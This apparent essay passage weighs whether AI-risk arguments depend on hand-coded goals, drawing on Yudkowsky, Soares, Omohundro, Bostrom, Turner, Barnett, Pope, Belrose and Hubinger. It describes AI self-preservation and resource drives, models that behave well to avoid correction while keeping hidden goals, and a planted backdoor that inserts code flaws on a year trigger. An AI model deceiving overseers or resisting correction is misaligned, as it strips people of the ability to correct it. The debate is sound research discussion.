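Only two of the eight cases concern risk. One was a joint decision, and the other was an expectation implied by a survey that did not separate people by training. None of the eight is a forecast by a veteran of symbolic AI about whether a particular harm would happen. Brooks's lists contain 43 entries, and none of the 14 on AI and robotics is about harm. In the closest entry, from his list on cars, he predicts that no car will use a programmed solution to the "trolley problem", a choice between two harmful outcomes, in a real accident before 2050. His newer forecast that companies will have to constrain language models to prevent dangerous uses runs until 2036, and he gave no measure for scoring it.

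Etzioni's 2016 poll also measured only views on capability. The fellows who ruled out superintelligence within ten years were right, since AI had not clearly met his definition of it by then.

As the surveys suggested, a low estimate of risk can come from doubts about capability. The estimate depends on two things:

chance of harm = chance that AI becomes capable enough × chance of harm if it does

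Suppose one expert-systems veteran gives neural networks a 10% chance of becoming capable enough to cause harm, and a 50% chance of causing it if they do. Another veteran puts those chances at 50% and 10%. Both estimate the overall chance of harm at 5%. The first doubts that neural networks will get far but thinks powerful ones would be very dangerous. The second expects more progress and trusts people to control the results. If neural networks then become capable enough, the first should raise the estimate to 50% and the second to only 10%.

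Bundy's 2017 argument relied on AI remaining narrow, which puts him closer to the first veteran. Hofstadter's alarm in 2023 looks like the first veteran's change of mind.

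## Whether AI safety arguments also rest on hand-coded systems

Some critics of AI safety research say that the best-known arguments for extreme risk rest on the assumption that an AI is a program pursuing a goal someone wrote into it, and are therefore wrong about neural networks trained on human text. If the critics are right, some of the people most afraid of AI share a mistaken assumption with veterans of symbolic AI who expect a programmer to correct the goal.

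*More Was Possible* (2025) is Clara Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She charges that the book's argument still rests on ideas about hand-coded systems. Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, and Collier calls him the founder of the AI safety field. In her account, his blog posts from around 2008 described hand-coded AI and the 2025 book describes neural networks, but he still concludes that a superintelligent machine would kill everyone. Collier also worries about superintelligence, but thinks such a large change in the technology should have changed the argument.

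### Goals in the original arguments

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their makers take special care. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defended this idea under the name instrumental convergence, and Russell illustrated it with the example of a robot that fetches coffee.

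Omohundro named neural networks and expert systems among the designs he had in mind. He did not assume that programmers would write the goal down, because he thought advanced systems would work out an explicit goal for themselves. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little for each swap. After three swaps it has what it started with and less money. Omohundro argued that a system able to rewrite itself would try to remove these cycles, and economists have shown that sufficiently consistent preferences can be expressed as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The argument is weakest in assuming that the system would rewrite itself this way. The mathematics describes a perfectly consistent system but does not show that training produces one, or that a slightly inconsistent system would correct itself.

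Yudkowsky's early work pictured AI as something people would design part by part. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divided a mind into specialized processes on five levels, from code up to deliberation. In a 2007 essay, he imagined a machine that grants wishes literally. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and the machine throws her out. The wish didn't mention her health, but Yudkowsky argued that adding it would still leave something out, because people value too many things to list.

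In a 2008 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized both logical and neural-network AI. He mocked the idea that neural networks were a revolution, since they had gone 30 years without producing general intelligence. But he was just as sure that traditional logic-based programs would fail, even on a computer the size of the moon. He called a neural network easier to analyse than a logic program, because people did most of the logic program's real work before typing in its statements. By 2023 he was describing modern networks as "giant inscrutable matrices".

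In a 2017 talk, Soares also used the example of a machine that follows its instructions literally, retelling the story of Mickey Mouse enchanting a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom's program gives a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and the broom does whatever makes the expected score highest. If it calculates a 99% chance that the cauldron is full, one more bucket might raise that to 99.9%. That adds 0.009 to the expected score, and flooding the floor doesn't lower the score, so the broom keeps pouring. A penalty of 0.05 for a wet floor would stop it, but as with the coffee robot, one penalty would not cover everything else that could go wrong.

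Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has similar examples, such as an AI told to make people smile that might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Bostrom wrote that the AI might well understand what its programmers had meant, but its final goal would come from "the code that represents this goal". However, in his chapter on giving an AI values, he treats writing them all out by hand as unpromising and discusses several alternatives, including having the AI learn them.

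Stuart Russell's argument in *Human Compatible* (2019) does not depend on systems being hand-coded. It applies to any machine that pursues a fixed objective, whether or not its behaviour is learned. Russell proposed instead building machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour.

### Whether a trained system pursues its reward

Alex Turner attacked the premise that a system trained on an objective will pursue that objective. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward above all else, and that people should not read a reward as a statement of how good an outcome is. Reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" by strengthening whatever computations led to it. In a common form of reinforcement learning, each weight changes like this:

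change in weight = step size × reward × (effect of that weight on the log-probability of the action taken)

The reward only sets how strongly the training step reinforces what the agent has just done. If developers reward a robot for putting rubbish away, training strengthens the parts of its network that recognize rubbish and move the robot towards it. The robot need not represent the reward at all. Soares's broom, by contrast, checks its score before every action.

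*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that many reinforcement-learning algorithms do aim at reward. One example is a program that simulates possible moves and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Turner's argument therefore applies better to some ways of building AI than to others, and it may or may not apply to an agent that combines a trained network with explicit planning.

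Where it applies, Turner's argument weakens the fear that an AI will seize control of its own reward signal, but not the fear that it will learn an unintended goal. If reward only shapes a network, even a correct reward doesn't guarantee that the network will learn the intended goal, as the CoinRun agent showed.

### Knowing what people value

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) disputed a different premise, that it is hard to give a machine a usable account of what people value. He pointed out that anyone could ask the language model GPT-4 whether an outcome was good or bad and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's. GPT-4 also usually did what users meant, so a later model would probably not flood the room when asked to fill a cauldron.

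Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers had expected it to be hard both to write a function that ranks outcomes roughly as a person would and to get an AI to care about that function. He did not accuse them of predicting that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. He thought GPT-4 had made the first task look much easier and that the researchers should therefore have become more optimistic. In his view, the complexity of human values shows only that AI has to learn them, because nobody could write them out by hand.

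Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread him, and that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting human values into the superintelligence's preferences, and that the complexity of those values made this harder because there was more to get exactly right. Another participant compared asking GPT-4 what is good to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers, which also gives access to human judgment but which nobody thinks solves the problem. Others objected that a stranger on the phone is slower than a superintelligence and lacks context, while a language model built into an AI could share all of that AI's information.

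MIRI's documents support part of Barnett's reading. In its 2017 technical agenda, MIRI called it implausible, if not impossible, to write out an operator's full intentions even for simple tasks. But it also said that programmers can't write a rule for recognizing cats, although a system can learn to recognize them, and proposed that AI learn values the same way. So MIRI considered specification hard, but it did not expect anyone to write out human values by hand. One of its researchers also conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people at science.

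A simple calculation shows why the two sides could agree about GPT-4 and still disagree about the danger. Suppose a good outcome requires both a usable account of human values and an AI that cares about it:

chance of success = chance of a usable account × chance that the AI cares

A pessimist who began with 20% and 10% would give success a 2% chance. If GPT-4 raised the first figure to 80%, the chance of success would rise fourfold to 8%, as Barnett's argument suggests, but the pessimist would still expect disaster. Yudkowsky also said that the arrival of AI through deep learning was a "huge update against alignment success" because the technique is so opaque. If that reduced the second figure from 10% to 2.5%, the chance of success would return to 2%. An unchanged conclusion can therefore be reasonable, but only if the opacity of deep learning offsets the gain from GPT-4, and Yudkowsky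 gave no figures to show that it does.

An account of human values that works in conversation might also fail when a powerful system searches for the plan it rates highest. If GPT-4 wrongly rated one plan in a million as excellent, few users would notice. A system that searched a billion plans would find about 1,000 of these mistakes and might choose one. This problem doesn't depend on anyone hand-coding the values.

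### Evolution as a model of training

Much of Yudkowsky's case never depended on programmers writing an AI's goals by hand. He often compares training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. He argues that training an AI towards a goal may likewise produce a mind that wants something else.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who then put the chance of doom at about 5%, considers this comparison between evolution and AI training close to worthless. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope (2023) argued that evolution changes the genome, which sets up how a brain learns but has little direct influence on what it learns, whereas training a neural network changes the weights that hold its learned behaviour. He also argued that people who grew up with ice cream learned to like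 it in a world that already had it, because its sugar and fat set off the brain's rewards, rather than carrying over tastes learned in a different environment. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding bad actions, though he admits that this is not easy, because modern reward functions are often learned too and nobody knows exactly what they reward.

Pope also rejected Yudkowsky's picture of possible minds as a vast sphere with all of humanity in one tiny part. The minds that developers can build soon will come from a few similar training methods and mostly from human text, so he expects them to be much more like people than a mind picked at random from the sphere. In one experiment he cites, researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by adjusting only 40 numbers. This suggests that training explores a small part of what a network could become, but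 it gives little evidence about whether that part is safe.

In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares (2023) defended the comparison with evolution. He argued that squirrels' not using birth control is no evidence that they wouldn't use it if they became clever enough to invent it. Similarly, a model may behave well only because it does not yet have the options that would reveal its goals. Soares also argued that people's first theories often fail in new conditions, as Newton's mechanics did at very high speeds. Scientists can usually correct such failures, but he thinks a first failure with a superintelligence would be fatal.

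Pope's criticism makes evolution a poor guide to how often training will go wrong, but it can't show that training won't go wrong. Experiments on goal misgeneralization found the same kind of mismatch in neural networks, and their results don't depend on the comparison with evolution. Most of those networks were small, however, and their failures were nothing like a takeover. The work on emergent misalignment supports both sides. The model's bad behaviour was recognizably human, as Pope would expect, but it included praise for Nazis, so whether a model's resemblance to people is reassuring depends on which people it resembles.

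### Whether training would remove a hidden plan

In late 2023 Pope and Nora Belrose published an essay called "AI is easy to control". Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, reports that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. They disputed the premise that people can't control a mind they don't understand. They called neural networks "white boxes" because developers can adjust every weight in a network, whereas a parent can influence a child's brain only from outside, with words, rewards and punishments.

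Soares took this to mean that people could understand networks, and objected that having the weights is very different from knowing what they do. Pope answered that Soares, who said he had only skimmed the essay, had missed the point, which was that training can shape a network precisely even if the people training it have no idea how it works. In the discussion of Byrnes's response, Belrose denied that the argument depended on future AI resembling a language model. She wrote that it would hold in a wide range of cases, as long as developers aligned the AI by this kind of direct adjustment.

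Belrose and Pope applied the argument to an AI that secretly plans to kill its developers. They wrote that training would make the plan less likely, because the parts of the network that support it could be doing something more useful. But a training step changes a weight only as far as the weight affects the measured error. If a plan never influences the model's answers during training, it adds nothing to the error. The only pressure against it then comes from other uses for the weights that support it, and nobody knows how strong that pressure would be.

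In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The researchers had planted it deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would develop it on its own.

Belrose and Pope also argued that human values are easy for a network to learn. Soares replied, as Yudkowsky had to Barnett, that knowing what people want is different from caring about it. Pope said that he and Belrose were making a claim about caring. He thought human values are such simple and useful features that a network will start to base decisions on them well before it is capable enough to destroy civilization. Soares expected the opposite, and neither offered measurements. Pope's prediction is about the order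 in which networks learn things, so researchers could partly test it by tracking what models base their decisions on during training.

### Grown, not built

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares had centred their case on learned systems. The second chapter of their book describes AIs as "grown", meaning that training produces them and nobody designs their inner workings. Its online companion, *Resources for Chapter 2*, says that AIs are unlike handcrafted software and violate many assumptions people make about human inventions. This is almost the opposite of the picture of hand-coded AI that critics attribute to them.

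Other researchers had already worked out a version of the argument for learned systems. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, considers what happens if training produces a network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the training objective. A network that understood its situation might behave well so that it could avoid correction and pursue its own goal later. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Richard Ngo and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to models trained on human feedback. It argues that such models could learn goals that reach beyond their training tasks and seek power to achieve them.

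These authors changed most steps of the older argument:

| Step | If people write the goal | If training produces the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Why the goal is wrong | The programmers left something out | Several goals fit the training data equally well |
| Why better wording doesn't fix it | Nobody can list everything people value | The network never reads the objective as an instruction |
| Why understanding people doesn't help | The AI does what the code says | The AI has learned to want something else |
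| Why the goal is dangerous | Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal | The same |

Collier finds a tension in the new version of the argument. In 2006, Yudkowsky expected people to build AI by design, yet he reached the same conclusion because he thought an AI's values would change drastically as it improved itself. If the danger comes from superintelligence itself, it shouldn't matter how people make today's models. If it does matter, reassuring evidence from today's models should count too. Collier notes that developers largely stopped the open hostility of early chatbots such as Microsoft's "Sydney", and that the book leaves this out.

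Yudkowsky and Soares could legitimately answer that they have two separate reasons for the same fear, but each reason would then need its own support. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. They have a stake in this because they run an AI company and were answering people who say its work will destroy the world. But Lawfare, which has no such stake, also calls the book's central thesis unproven. It lists three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

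### How far the charge holds

The charge that AI safety arguments also rest on hand-coded systems is about half right historically. The genie, the broom and the smiling faces all involve a machine that takes a stated goal literally, and current language models seldom fail that way. People who learned about AI risk from those stories may well expect the wrong failures. But Omohundro, Bostrom and MIRI all considered systems that learn, and two of the three explicitly doubted that anyone could write out human values by hand.

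These arguments also do not seem to come from experience with expert systems. Yudkowsky never worked on them and dismissed the logic-based tradition, Omohundro had done research in machine learning, and Bostrom is a philosopher. Of the four, only Russell did his early work in symbolic AI. The idea of an agent that maximizes a utility function comes from economics and decision theory, and both symbolic and non-symbolic AI researchers have used it.

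The charge that AI safety arguments rest on hand-coded systems mostly fails against current arguments, because goal misgeneralization requires a learned system and a correct objective. But some safety writing still reflects the older picture. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, a reply to Belrose and Pope, still says that developers need a utility function that is safe for a superintelligence to maximize. Hubinger and colleagues defined the kind of network that worried them as one that searches for whatever scores highest on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Nobody writes that objective, but the definition gives the network a goal much like the broom's.

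The argument that misaligned AI would almost certainly kill everyone depends on the system pursuing one goal consistently in every situation. A model that misbehaves only in some situations can still do serious damage. Today's models often act differently when a user rewords a question, but developers are training them to work on long tasks without supervision, which could make their aims more consistent. Whether it will is an empirical question, and someone who answers it by picturing a utility maximizer has assumed consistent aims without evidence.

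### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Even if every argument for extreme risk had begun with hand-coded programs, the conclusion could still be true, and better support for it could come later. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a belief is false because its origins were flawed.

In their dispute, Pope and Yudkowsky each make accusations of this kind. Yudkowsky had suggested that optimists had not yet run into the real problems. Pope found this patronizing, but said it did not show that Yudkowsky was wrong, "only that he's annoying", and went on to argue against the view. He also accused Yudkowsky of importing habits from computer security, where a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none because attackers adapt. Pope argued that a training method that produces good values 99% of the time will keep doing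 so, because nobody is trying to defeat it.

Yudkowsky admires security engineers, but whether their habits suit AI depends on whether a trained model could itself become the attacker, which Pope accepts is possible, and on how much harm one failure could do. If training produced good values 99% of the time, about ten of 1,000 separately trained systems would still have bad values.

A belief's origin matters when someone offers experience in place of a reason. If a veteran of symbolic AI says only that forty years in the field have taught them not to worry, it is fair to ask whether they spent any of that time working on neural networks. Once they give a reason, other people can check it. Kaplan's appeal to bad design fits the CoinRun agent poorly, and would do so even if he had never sold an expert system. Lenat's doubts about language models' explanations were sound even though he had built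 a rival system.
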